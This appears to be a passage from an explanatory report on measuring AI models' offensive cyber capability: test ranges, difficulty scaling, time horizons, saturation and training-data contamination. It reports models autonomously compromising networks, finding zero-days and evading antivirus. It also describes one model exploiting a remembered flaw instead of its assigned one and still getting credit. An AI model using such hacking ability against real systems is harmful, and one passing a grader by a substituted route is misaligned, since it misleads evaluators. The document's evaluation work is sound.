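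Without a planted route, a model's failure is harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. If AISI had tested only that model, it could not have known whether the network had a way in. The Astra runs showed that it did. The same uncertainty makes it hard to compare ranges. AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say precisely how much harder.

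### No defenders, and an accidental head start

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The models' cyber safeguards were off, and endpoint protection worked automatically, but no person or AI system was watching for intrusions and responding to them. In April, the institute had said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Zero Energy provides only part of that, so it can't show whether a model would escape a real security team's notice for the median 15.4 hours it took to finish.

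Zorz lists further limits from the technical report. The computers lacked security updates issued from September 2026 onward. A Windows feature that helps protect credentials was off because it did not work well with the range's virtual machines. The goal was also narrow, so the test did not measure whether a model could steal the company's research or do lasting damage.

Other differences from a real company could have helped or hindered the models. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that most organisations have. Attackers often get in through these, but a larger network would also have given the models more to search.

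An error in the network's configuration also let the models reach protected internal systems from the start. The models still had no credentials, but in effect they began as an attacker who already has a foothold inside the company. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the models could have broken in from outside. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately.

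The result is still useful despite this error, because many real attackers get a first foothold by other means, such as a stolen password, and the models still had to find their own way from there to the research computers. The error also shows how hard it is to rule out unintended weaknesses in a range. A government institute, a specialist security firm and expert reviewers all worked on Zero Energy and still missed one. Real networks usually contain many more mistakes.

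Despite these limits, AISI says readers should treat the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that it establishes the models' minimum ability but not their maximum. A model that succeeds in every run could also have passed a harder test, but the range cannot measure how much harder. Better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results, but AISI tested none of these.

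The result sets a minimum only for what the models can do on a network like Zero Energy, with the same head start and nobody monitoring it. Their success rate against a company with a competent security team could be lower than 12 out of 12, and no published run on Zero Energy tests this. The result also can't be used to compare OpenAI's models with other developers', because AISI had so far run only OpenAI's models on the range. It intends to test others.

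### AgentCyberRange, an open alternative

Researchers elsewhere cannot repeat AISI's tests independently because the institute does not offer its ranges as a public benchmark. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai has built a benchmark that anyone can download. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes eight ranges with 156 machines in total and a separate set of 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. The web tasks test whether a model can get a first foothold from outside, and the ranges test what it can do afterwards.

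Of the 110 web flaws, 18 were zero-days, 56 were known flaws, and 36 were flaws the team added deep inside ordinary functions of the applications, so that a model has to explore to find them. On the ranges, only 43 of the 156 machines belong to an attack route. The other 113 are decoys, which imitate the many machines on a real network that are of no use to an attacker.

The ranges have known routes, but the researchers can vary how much they tell the model. At minimum, it receives only the address of its entry point. They can also give it a map of the network, or both the map and details of the weaknesses. To measure progress, the grader checks each machine for markers the model has left. Some markers have to be in a place that only an administrator can use, so the grader can distinguish full control from limited access.

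GPT-5.5 did best of the six models. With the least information, it solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the range tasks, averaged over three attempts. With the most information, including full details of the weaknesses, it still solved only 33.0% and 46.3%, so finding the flaws was only part of the difficulty.

Liu and colleagues examined the failures and found problems that single-task tests can't reveal. Models spent many steps on machines with no usable weakness. After taking over a useful machine, they often failed to search it for information that would have led them further. On the web tasks, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page but 11% of those six away.

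Results also varied between attempts. If a range task counts as solved when any of the three attempts succeeds, GPT-5.5's score rises from 31.7% to 43.9%. In one attempt it failed to break into a vulnerable service with a standard tool, but in another it got into the same service by writing its own exploit.

Some of these ranges include the active defenses that Zero Energy lacked: antivirus software, *honeypots* (fake systems set up to reveal intruders) and, in a few cases, a defending AI agent that reacts to suspicious activity. Models could sometimes get past the antivirus software, but they repeatedly set off the honeypots and left warnings in the logs. These results support RAND's argument that offensive cyber tests should include active defenders, because they show that a model can be good at gaining access and still be easy to catch.

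The scores on AgentCyberRange can't be meaningfully compared with the higher scores on Zero Energy because the tests are too different. Liu and colleagues stopped each AgentCyberRange task after two hours, and on the ranges they also allowed at most 500 steps. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than four hours. Liu and colleagues also tested older models. Claude Opus 4.7's average of 15.0% on the range tasks excludes 12 runs in which it refused to continue.

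Publishing the tasks lets other researchers check the results and test new models. It also risks putting the solutions into a future model's training data, which is a smaller risk for a range that a government keeps private.

### Real phones and real software

Every range described so far is a network that researchers built for testing. The most direct way to avoid this artificiality is to test on a network that people actually use. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested ten human professionals, six existing AI agents and their own new agent, ARTEMIS, on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals' results give a human baseline on a real network. But a live network keeps changing, and its owners fix the flaws that testers report, so researchers can't test next year's model under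 the same conditions.

Searching for zero-days in widely used software has a similar drawback. Finding a new flaw is strong evidence of a model's ability to find them, but the result depends on which software the testers chose, when they looked, what tools they used and how lucky they were. A flaw may also be useless to an attacker if it is in a part of the program that the owner never runs.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a test meant to combine real systems with repeatable conditions. The targets are physical phones and routers, databases, networks and widely used software, with their normal defences in place wherever the setup allows. Irregular plants no flaws in them and does not tell the model where to look. GPT-6 Astra did better on the tasks labelled Hard than on those labelled Medium.

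Irregular fixes three parts of each task before the run. The *environment* is the system under attack, including its exact version and settings. Even one extra app on a phone may open a way in or close one. The *objective* is the result the model must achieve, such as reading a protected file or keeping access after the device restarts. The *configuration* sets the model's starting access, tools, information and budget. In one task, the environment is a phone, the configuration gives the model control of an app with no special permissions, and the objective is to obtain a file from the Downloads folder.

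The model may use any flaw it finds to get from the starting point to the objective, including one that nobody knew about, and it gets full credit if it succeeds. Zero Energy is similar in this respect, but this test uses software that millions of people use, so a flaw that a model finds may affect people outside the test. Irregular says that the first runs revealed previously unknown flaws in several systems and that it is reporting them to the makers. In one task on a mobile device, a model combined several flaws to reach private information.

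Grading is harder when the model can choose its own route, as in BountyBench's detection tasks. Irregular therefore checks only the outcome. Each system contains a hidden flag or similar secret that the model can obtain only by achieving the objective. ExploitGym uses a similar check but also requires the model to use an assigned flaw.

Partial progress is harder to measure, because there is no list of steps to check. Irregular places markers around the system that show when a model has reached somewhere it shouldn't be. On one phone, Irregular installed an app with a distinctive name. A web browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are on the phone, so if a model working through the browser mentions that name, it has very probably got past one of the phone's protections. Human experts review the cases that need interpretation. An AI system helps them read the records, and Irregular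 calibrates it against the experts' grades.

Some tasks deliberately use old versions of software with known flaws. Irregular labels these separately from tasks on current software, which require the model to find a new flaw. Over time, flaws in current software also become public and developers fix them. Irregular therefore compares models only when it runs them at the same time on the same dated version of the whole test.

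Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Irregular builds the tasks, runs the models, grades the results and sells evaluations to developers. In its account of the design, Irregular promises a fuller report on the tasks, scoring and results. AgentCyberRange is much easier to check, though most of its machines are simulations.

Failures on FrontierCyber are also hard to interpret, as they are on Zero Energy. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any task in the hardest group, Elite. The models may have missed a route that a better attacker would find, or some of those systems may have had no route to the objective. Irregular accepts that a single task can mislead in this way and judges a model by its results across the whole set. To do that, the firm has to estimate how hard each task is before anyone has solved it.

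## How is the difficulty of a hacking task measured?

A score on a hacking test means little without some measure of how hard the tasks were, because solving half of a set of beginners' puzzles shows much less skill than solving half of a set meant for experts. Test builders can't observe difficulty directly, so they estimate it from the experience a task demands, the time people take to complete it, or the share of models that solve it.

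### Experience, time and success rates

The quickest method is to ask experts to rate the tasks. On AISI's scale, an apprentice-level task requires less than a year of experience, and an expert-level task typically requires more than ten years. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that a model first completed an expert-level task in 2025. Experts can label a task that nobody has attempted, but the labels only rank tasks and don't show how much harder one level is than the next.

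Cybench measures a puzzle's difficulty by the time that the first human team took to solve it. This is a real measurement that competition organisers have already recorded. However, it may not reflect the work a puzzle requires, because the first team to solve it is the quickest of many, may have several members, and may have worked on other puzzles first.

Another approach is to estimate how long one expert would need. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its main suite of small, self-contained hacking tasks and asked experts to estimate times for the rest. It considers timings more objective than the alternatives, though a different expert might have been faster or slower. The method assumes that longer tasks are harder, which is often true, but a long task may consist of many routine steps and a short one may depend on a single difficult idea.

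The share of models that solve a task measures difficulty for machines directly, but it depends on which models were tested. AISI has published results for at least five models on The Last Ones, going back to GPT-4o, and two of them completed it. It has tested three models on Zero Energy, all much newer than GPT-4o, and two completed it. This measure would therefore wrongly rank Zero Energy as the easier range.

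How hard a task is for people often differs from how hard it is for an AI model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. Its results include a likely example. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks in the suite that would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt, though an earlier version of the same model had solved only 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles. The newer version was stronger, which may explain part of the gap, but a task can also take a whole day without requiring ten years of experience.

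Difficulty labels based on people also go out of date when people get better tools. In RAND's research, both novices and technically trained participants found the harder puzzles very difficult, even with eight hours and help from August 2025 chatbots. RAND now reports that people with no cybersecurity expertise can solve all of these puzzles using AI agents. The puzzles are still as hard for someone working alone, but that difficulty no longer indicates how many people could solve them.

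Hacking tasks that take people longer also tend to take AI models more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled person would need for each of 78 tasks with the fewest tokens that any of 11 models used to solve it. A task that takes a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens, though tasks varied a lot around this trend. The comparison can include only tasks that some model solved, so it can't show whether the unsolved ones are long or difficult in some other way.

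### The logistic model

Exam boards face a similar problem when they compare candidates who sat different papers. Test theory, the branch of statistics they use, estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions together. Applied to AI models and hacking tasks, its standard formula is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that the model solves the task, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and b is the task's difficulty on the same scale. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. The task's *discrimination*, a, sets how sharply P rises as ability passes difficulty. For example, consider two models, one with ability one unit above the task's difficulty and the other one unit below. If a is 1, they succeed 73% and 27% of the time. If a is 3, they succeed 95% and 5% of the time, so the task separates them well. If a is 0.3, they succeed 57% and 43% of the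 time, so the result is weak evidence of which is better.

To use the formula, researchers record which models solved which tasks and find the values of θ, b and a that best fit the results. This is better than counting how many models solved each task because it accounts for how strong each model is. For example, a task that only weak models have tried and failed may not be very hard.

The formula also shows why AISI can't say how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. When a model succeeds in some attempts and fails in others, its success rate gives a fairly good estimate of the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty. If it always succeeds or always fails, the results show only which of the two is greater. Zero Energy's difficulty therefore lies between the ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, which always failed, and that of the two Astra models, but these results can't locate it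 more precisely. Human time doesn't help much either, because the builders planted no route whose steps an expert could time.

A more basic weakness is that the formula gives each model a single ability, which implies that a better model has a better chance on every task. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set. Improvement also varies by type of skill. Irregular reports that in its single-task tests, average success rose from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but only from 51% to 52% on evading detection, a difference that a single number for ability would hide.

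### From difficulty to a time horizon

The difficulty scale in test theory has no natural unit. A minister or a company director can't interpret a difficulty of 2.3, but can understand "a task that takes an expert an hour". In 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research non-profit, proposed a measure based on the time humans need to complete a task. As *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains, they fitted a logistic curve to a model's success rate against the logarithm of that time. The *time horizon* is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%.

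The measure follows from the formula above in two steps. First, replace the difficulty b with log₂(t), where t is the human time for the task. Difficulty now rises by one unit whenever the task's length doubles. Then write the model's ability on the same scale, as log₂(h):

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The fit now uses the same slope, a, for all tasks. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by exp(a).

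If a model has a 60-minute horizon at 50% success and a slope of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, then halving the task length doubles its odds of success. The odds are 1 to 1 at 60 minutes, 2 to 1 at 30 minutes, and 4 to 1 at 15 minutes. Odds of 4 to 1 are a success rate of 80%, so the model's horizon at 80% success is 15 minutes.

The gap between those figures depends entirely on the slope. If the slope were twice as steep, the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes, and if it were half as steep, less than 4 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how reliably they do short tasks. Comparing one study's 50% horizon with another's 80% horizon also makes no sense.

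The logistic curve is only one possible shape. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that a model might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. The success rate of a model with a one-hour horizon would then halve with each additional hour of work. Its 80% horizon would be about 19 minutes, close to the logistic curve's 15, but the two curves diverge for long tasks. The model would complete a four-hour task 6% of the time on Ord's assumption and 20% of the time on the logistic curve. A horizon is therefore most reliable when it falls near the middle of the data used to estimate it.

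Ord has since concluded that the risk of failure per minute probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* objects that success rates across many tasks can't establish this, because tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. Suppose a model's success rate halves with every 15 minutes of task length on the harder half of a set of tasks, but only with every four hours on the easier half. Over the whole set, success falls from 100% to 45% as task length rises to one hour, but only from 45% to 36% as it rises to two. The risk seems to decline sharply after the first hour, even though it is constant within every task. A time horizon therefore summarises how a model did on a particular set of tasks, but doesn't show that their length caused its failures.

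### How fast the horizons have grown

Several researchers have applied METR's method to hacking. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes estimates from June 2025 based on five benchmarks. AISI uses its own tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The table shows how long the horizon took to double and, where available, the horizon of the best models at the time.

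| Estimate | Doubling time | Best models' horizon | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | about 5 months | 6 minutes | 50% |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | over an hour | 50% |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | – | 80% |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 5.7 months | about 3 hours | 50% |

Peters and AISI both measured time horizons for the best models of mid-2025 at the same success rate, but AISI's horizon is more than ten times as long. Much of the gap may come from the human completion times they used. In a discussion of his first results, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), Peters agreed with a reader that Cybench's times are hard to compare with other human completion times. He had used them as his main guide when estimating times for other puzzles, and thought this could be a significant reason why his horizons were so low. If the fastest team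 solves a puzzle in 6 minutes and a typical expert takes an hour, the choice between those two times changes the horizon tenfold.

The doubling times agree much better than the horizons because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor changes the horizons but not their rate of growth. On a logarithmic scale, it moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The rate changes only when the error factor depends on the length of the task. For instance, experts might estimate short tasks correctly but overestimate long ones, and models would then appear to progress faster than they had. This is a serious possibility for AISI's figures, because AISI has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks.

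The fall in AISI's estimate of the doubling time, from 8 months to 4.7, doesn't show that growth sped up between November and February. AISI called the first figure an upper bound, and its trend began in early 2023, when the best models managed tasks of less than ten minutes. The second figure covers only the period since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. Growth has sped up over these years, and Lyptus's results show the same pattern, with a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024.

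The 4.7-month figure is fairly robust in other respects. Leaving out any one model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. However, the figure applies to restricted conditions, in which AISI gave models a simple harness and 2.5 million tokens per task, compared with the 100 million it allowed on its ranges. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

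AISI could not tell how far above these trends Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were. The longest task in the suite would take an expert 12 hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Fitting a logistic curve requires tasks that the model often fails. Without them, the data can't show where the curve starts to fall, and the estimated horizon could be almost any large number.

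In a later analysis, AISI raised the budget to 50 million tokens per task. The best models' 80% horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, and the trend for models released over the previous year became about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9. AISI concludes that the doubling time depends partly on the budget, because newer models make better use of additional tokens.

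The 14-hour figure is less certain than the increase itself. It exceeds the longest task AISI had described in the suite, so it probably relies on extending the curve beyond the data. AISI had also said earlier that success rates without the 2.5-million-token limit were too high to calculate horizons. Its later method makes the calculation possible by adding a penalty on extreme estimates, but when a model solves nearly everything, the result depends partly on the strength of that penalty. It seems safe to conclude that tests with the smaller budget greatly understated the best models' horizons, but not that the true figure was 14 hours.

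### Predicting difficulty without a known route

Irregular can't rely on expert completion times to measure the difficulty of FrontierCyber's tasks, because experts may not be able to finish them. The firm instead predicts each task's difficulty from features of the target and the goal, and sorts the tasks into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite bands.

Some of these features concern the software: the programming language, how readable and exposed the code is, how complex the system is, how closely researchers have examined it, and how often they have found flaws. Others concern the attack, such as the access the model starts with, the number of flaws it will probably have to combine, and the strength of the defences. For a phone or other device, Irregular starts with the most similar software it can score. If the task begins with a web link, for example, it uses the score for a browser. The firm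 then multiplies that score by factors for the point of entry, the goal and the device's settings.

After the runs, Irregular compares its predictions with which tasks the models solved, how far they got on the rest, and which techniques they used. In its published results for two OpenAI models, Irregular groups the tasks by predicted difficulty.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Elite | Tasks solved (of 226) |
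|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% | 15% | 17% | 0% | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 30% | 39% | 0% | 86 |

Neither model's success rate falls steadily from the easiest band to the hardest, as it would if the bands measured difficulty well. This could be due to chance if each band contains only a few tasks, and Irregular does not report how many each contains.

Some checks are possible using only the totals. Astra's scores on Medium and Hard tasks differ by nine percentage points. Even if the 226 tasks were split equally between those two bands, a gap that large would appear by chance about 15% of the time. The real bands must be smaller, so chance could easily explain the difference. Astra's drop from 63% on Easy tasks to 30% on Medium ones is much harder to attribute to chance, unless there are very few Easy tasks.

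There can also be at most 31 Elite tasks, if the percentages are shares of tasks solved. Sol solved 34 tasks and its success rate never exceeded 17% in any band, so the first three bands must contain at least 195 tasks. If there were only ten Elite tasks, Sol would have about a 16% chance of failing them all even if they were no harder for it than Hard ones. Astra's chance would be below 1%. The Elite band therefore probably contains harder tasks, or tasks that no one can solve, but nearly all the evidence comes from one model.

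The logistic formula provides another test of whether a single scale of difficulty applies to both models. If a is the same for every task, dividing one model's odds of success by the other's cancels out the difficulty b, so the ratio should be about the same in every band. Astra's odds were about 10 times Sol's on Easy tasks, 2.4 times on Medium and 3.1 times on Hard. Small numbers and the mixture of tasks within each band could produce some of this variation. Still, the pattern suggests that many tasks labelled Easy were easy for Astra but not for Sol, which is hard to reconcile with a single scale.

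One plausible reason is that Irregular's features describe what makes a system hard for people to attack, and hard-to-read code may be much less of an obstacle for a model. Another is that the suite mixes phones with databases, and newly discovered flaws with known ones in old software. A known flaw in a well-defended system could belong in the Hard band and still be easier for a model than an unknown flaw in a simpler system.

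The order of the bands matters because Irregular defines a model's capability as the highest level of difficulty it can reach. On the published results, both models reached Hard and neither reached Elite, so they would have the same capability, although Astra solved two and a half times as many tasks. The total number of tasks solved is better for comparing these two models because it doesn't depend on the labels. But it can't show how strong a target either model could defeat, which the bands were meant to measure.

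Irregular could correct the labels using the models' results, as its second round of scoring is meant to do. That would make the bands more accurate for models similar to those it has tested. But difficulty would then depend partly on which models had succeeded, so someone would have to check the revised bands on other models before using them as independent evidence.

Even an accurate difficulty label would become outdated. Researchers publish techniques and tools that can make an Elite task routine, and developers strengthen their software, which can make an easy task hard. This is one reason Irregular compares only models that it runs at the same time.

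## Why do fixed tests wear out?

In early 2024 the best models solved about 10% of Cybench's puzzles without help. By November 2025 they solved 82% of the same puzzles, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, and Claude Opus 4.6 later solved every one that Anthropic ran.

A fixed test can wear out for three reasons. Models may get good enough to solve its hardest tasks. Solutions may get into the training data, so that models recall answers instead of working them out. Or, as people disclose and patch flaws, the same tasks may no longer measure what they used to. The first two raise scores, but only the first means that the threat from AI models has grown.

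### Models outgrow the hardest tasks

A test reaches *saturation* when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Suppose two hypothetical models have abilities of 4 and 6, and a is 1 for every task. Under the logistic formula, they succeed about 98% and 99.8% of the time on tasks of difficulty 0, and about 27% and 73% of the time on tasks of difficulty 5. The difference in ability is the same in both cases, but it is much harder to detect on the easier tasks.

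On a test of 40 harder tasks, the weaker model would solve about 11 on average and the stronger model about 29. On a test of 40 easier tasks, the weaker model would get a perfect score almost half the time, so a perfect score would be poor evidence that a model was the stronger one.

Real tests contain tasks of varying difficulty, so they saturate gradually, and the last differences between models depend on a few hard tasks. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 scored 89%, 96% and 100% on Cybench, according to *Section 3*. Anthropic ran only 35 of the Cybench puzzles, so the gap between the two Opus models is about four puzzles.

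Tests can saturate quickly. OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on hacking puzzles in three months of 2025, according to Parameter's *OpenAI Warns New AI Models Could Enable Zero-Day Exploits and Complex Cyberattacks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company had retired its internal set of puzzles and a public test called CVE-Bench because both were saturated.

Fixed tests wear out even when their tasks are kept secret. Irregular writes its single-skill tasks in private and tries to avoid any overlap with published ones. Models scored near zero on the hard tasks until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn. Published solutions are unlikely to explain the rise, which Irregular attributes partly to better harnesses and training data as well as better reasoning. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was succeeding on every attempt in two of the three skill areas these tasks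 cover.

A new test can also be nearly saturated for one model and still hard for another. SRE-Bench asks models to work out what compiled programs do without seeing their source code. It uses 19 privately written programs to keep solutions out of training data. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while Claude Opus 5 scored 12.5%.

Irregular lists several uses for a saturated test. It can confirm that a model has reached a certain level. It can compare smaller models, which matters because a cheap model that anyone can download may worry defenders more than a stronger one behind safeguards. It can also catch regressions. If a new version of a model drops from 100% to 80%, either its training has damaged a skill or something in the harness has broken.

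The cost of success can also distinguish models with perfect scores, as it did on Zero Energy. But a high score confirms a minimum level of skill only if the model worked out the answers.

### Solutions leak into training data

Developers train models on enormous amounts of public text, including the solutions that hackers publish after competitions, the patches that maintainers release, and the articles in which researchers explain how a flaw works. *Contamination* means that test tasks or their solutions are in a model's training data.

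One way to look for it is to compare an old test with new tasks. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) describes AI agents attempting puzzles from live competitions, for which no solutions existed yet, and puzzles from NYU CTF Bench, a fixed set drawn from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. The environment and rules were the same. The agents solved 14.4% of the old puzzles and 6.3% of the live ones, as *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) summarises the results. The pattern held for models from three companies:

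| Model | Fixed set | Live competitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16.9% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.0% | 6.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 5.1% |

The live puzzles may simply have been harder. Lee, Bae and Yun checked this using the weights that CTFtime, a site that ranks hacking competitions, gives to each contest, and found the two groups broadly comparable. That is fairly weak evidence, since a weight for a whole contest doesn't measure the difficulty of any one puzzle. The researchers say that separating the effects of difficulty and contamination is very hard.

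He and colleagues also looked for direct signs of recall. They report 71 cases of memorisation and a 29% fall in success once these were removed. If that fall applies to the 14.4% average, the average would drop to about 10%, still well above 6.3%. The detected recall would then explain about half of the gap, and undetected recall, easier puzzles or both would have to explain the rest.

According to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, existing detectors look for statistical signs of memorisation across a whole test and can't determine whether a model worked out a particular solution itself. Test makers can therefore correct scores for contamination only roughly. The published history of Cybench scores, for example, includes older results that were adjusted downwards for this reason.

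How much a leak helps depends on what the grader accepts. In a competition puzzle with a fixed flag, a model that remembers the flag can pass without hacking anything. ExploitBench's challenges use fresh random values each time, so a model can't pass by copying a number from an article. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions containing fixed memory addresses, some of them plainly guesses, and none earned credit. They saw models using general techniques from their training data, as a human researcher would. They don't claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case.

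Remembering techniques is part of being good at hacking, so a test shouldn't try to exclude it. Remembering the solution to a particular task is different, because it gives no reason to expect success on the next task. Familiarity with a test's format falls between the two. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) hypothesizes that a model could improve its score by learning how such tests usually work, even if it had never seen the tasks. If this is right, replacing the tasks while keeping the format would not remove the whole advantage.

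### ExploitBench's perfect score

In May 2026, the leading model on ExploitBench averaged about 10 of the 16 achievements. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort it tested. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%.

OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each of the 41 flaws and combined what it achieved across them. If Astra ran its own code in any attempt, that flaw earned full credit. A score of 100% therefore means that Astra ran its own code at least once for every flaw, though it may have failed on other attempts. OpenAI had also updated the scoring and the equipment for the runs, which it says raised scores slightly.

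OpenAI warned that exposure to old vulnerabilities in training might have inflated the result. In one task, for example, Astra received the description and patch for a flaw but failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different known flaw, exploited that, and got full credit.

This differs slightly from the usual kind of contamination, because Astra did not remember the solution to its assigned task. The version of V8 in that task evidently contained a second flaw, and the grader checks what an exploit achieves rather than which flaw it uses. This becomes more likely the longer a program stays frozen, because researchers keep finding and publishing flaws in later versions, and some of those flaws are also present in the frozen one.

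The switch wouldn't matter to a real attacker, but ExploitBench is meant to measure whether a model can exploit a given flaw, and Astra had failed to do that. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 41 successes involved such a switch.

To get a cleaner measurement, the company built a replacement set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws from June to August 2026, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. They span 13 stable releases of Chrome. Astra scored 39% on this set, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored at most 11.5%.

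The new set shows that Astra can exploit some flaws that weren't described in its training data. It is also good evidence that Astra is better at this than Sol, since both models were tested on the same 20 flaws. During the runs, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which can't have been in its training data because nobody had published anything about them.

It is tempting to subtract 39 from 100 and conclude that memory accounted for 61 points of Astra's original score. There are several reasons not to:

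- The two scores probably follow different rules. Since 39% of 20 is 7.8, the new score can't be a simple count of flaws that Astra exploited at least once. It may be an average over repeated attempts. A flaw that a model exploits on half of its attempts would add only half a point to such an average, but the original rule would count it as fully solved 97% of the time.
- The new flaws may be harder to exploit. OpenAI warns in a footnote that some may not allow code execution at all under the test's conditions, so 100% may be impossible.
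- Twenty tasks is a small number. Eight successes on 20 independent tasks would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 19% and 64%.

Sol's results support this caution. Its score fell from 78.5% on the original test to 11.5% at best on the replacement, a larger drop than Astra's. This is probably partly because the original test gives credit for partial progress, while OpenAI describes the replacement as a test of full code execution. The drop would therefore be a poor measure of how much Sol had memorised.

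The replacement set will also wear out soon. The software flaws in it were new to Astra, but their patches are now public, and the training data of any model with a cutoff after the summer of 2026 may include them. OpenAI would then have to build another set.

### The world changes around a frozen test

A hacking test would become outdated even if models never improved and no solutions leaked, because people keep using, studying and repairing the software it is based on.

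The clearest case is a test of whether a model can find new flaws. In Irregular's assessment of Astra, the model found and exploited a zero-day in a widely used database system. Once the makers publish a fix, the task can only measure whether a model can exploit a known flaw. So if testers report the flaws that models find, each success uses up a discovery task.

Tests can also stop working. A target program depends on a lot of other software, and if the test downloads the latest versions each time it runs, an exploit that worked last year may fail today. Lee and Brumley report that this happened with CyberGym and with the collection of flaws it is based on. They locked every component they could identify to the version from its original date, which keeps the exploits working but also preserves all the old flaws.

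A test may lose relevance even if it still works. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite collections of network data from the 1990s that researchers used to test intrusion detectors. The collections were obsolete within two years but stayed in wide use for more than a decade. Similarly, a hacking test built from 2024 flaws can't be used to measure how a model handles types of flaw that became common in 2026.

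Irregular responds by taking *snapshots* of FrontierCyber. Each snapshot is a fixed version of the whole test at a particular time, and it records the tasks, the exact versions and settings of the target systems, the objectives, the starting conditions, the checks for success, the scoring rules and the date.

Irregular says that a run in June and a run of another model in September are not comparable, even if both use the same snapshot and so face identical systems. Suppose that a router in the snapshot has a flaw that nobody knows about in June, and that a researcher publishes it in July. The task is then easier for a model tested in September, which might only have to remember the flaw, than it was for the model tested in June, which had to discover it.

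Testing both models on the same day reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Irregular told OpenAI that it ran the tests without access to the public internet, so a model could learn of a new disclosure only through its training or from what the testers provided. The cutoff date of each model's training data therefore matters most, and it may differ by many months between two models tested on the same day. The newer model would usually have the advantage. That advantage could have contributed to Astra's lead over Sol on FrontierCyber, though it can't explain the zero-days that Astra found.

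### Freeze the test or refresh it?

Scores on a fixed test become less meaningful as models improve, solutions leak and software changes. Test makers can refresh the test, but then they can't tell whether a change in scores comes from the models or from the new tasks.

Developers have mostly chosen to refresh their tests. In July 2026, Anthropic added two tests, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench, to its evaluation of Claude Opus 5. OpenAI retired three of its older evaluations for Astra and reported six automated tests instead. Each change is reasonable, but readers will struggle to find a test they can follow through several years of system cards.

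Smaller changes are easier to miss. OpenAI ran Astra on an updated version of ExploitGym with 869 tasks, down from 898, and a reader who saw only the two headline percentages would not know that the tests differed. The smaller task count hardly affects the comparison, since Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be 17.5% of the original set and 18.1% of the updated one. The removal of the time limit probably matters more.

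Abdelnabi and colleagues compare the problem to measuring inflation. People don't buy the same goods they did 30 years ago, so statisticians regularly update the basket of goods whose prices they track. The researchers suggest that security tests similarly combine a stable set of tasks for long-term comparison with a second set that changes as people disclose new flaws and hold new competitions.

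Testers can continue a trend line after the tasks change by running the same model on both the old and new sets. Suppose an older model solves 50% of the old tasks and 27% of the new ones. If a is 1, the logistic formula implies that the new tasks are one unit harder. A newer model that solves 73% of the new tasks is then two units more able than the older model and should solve about 88% of the old tasks.

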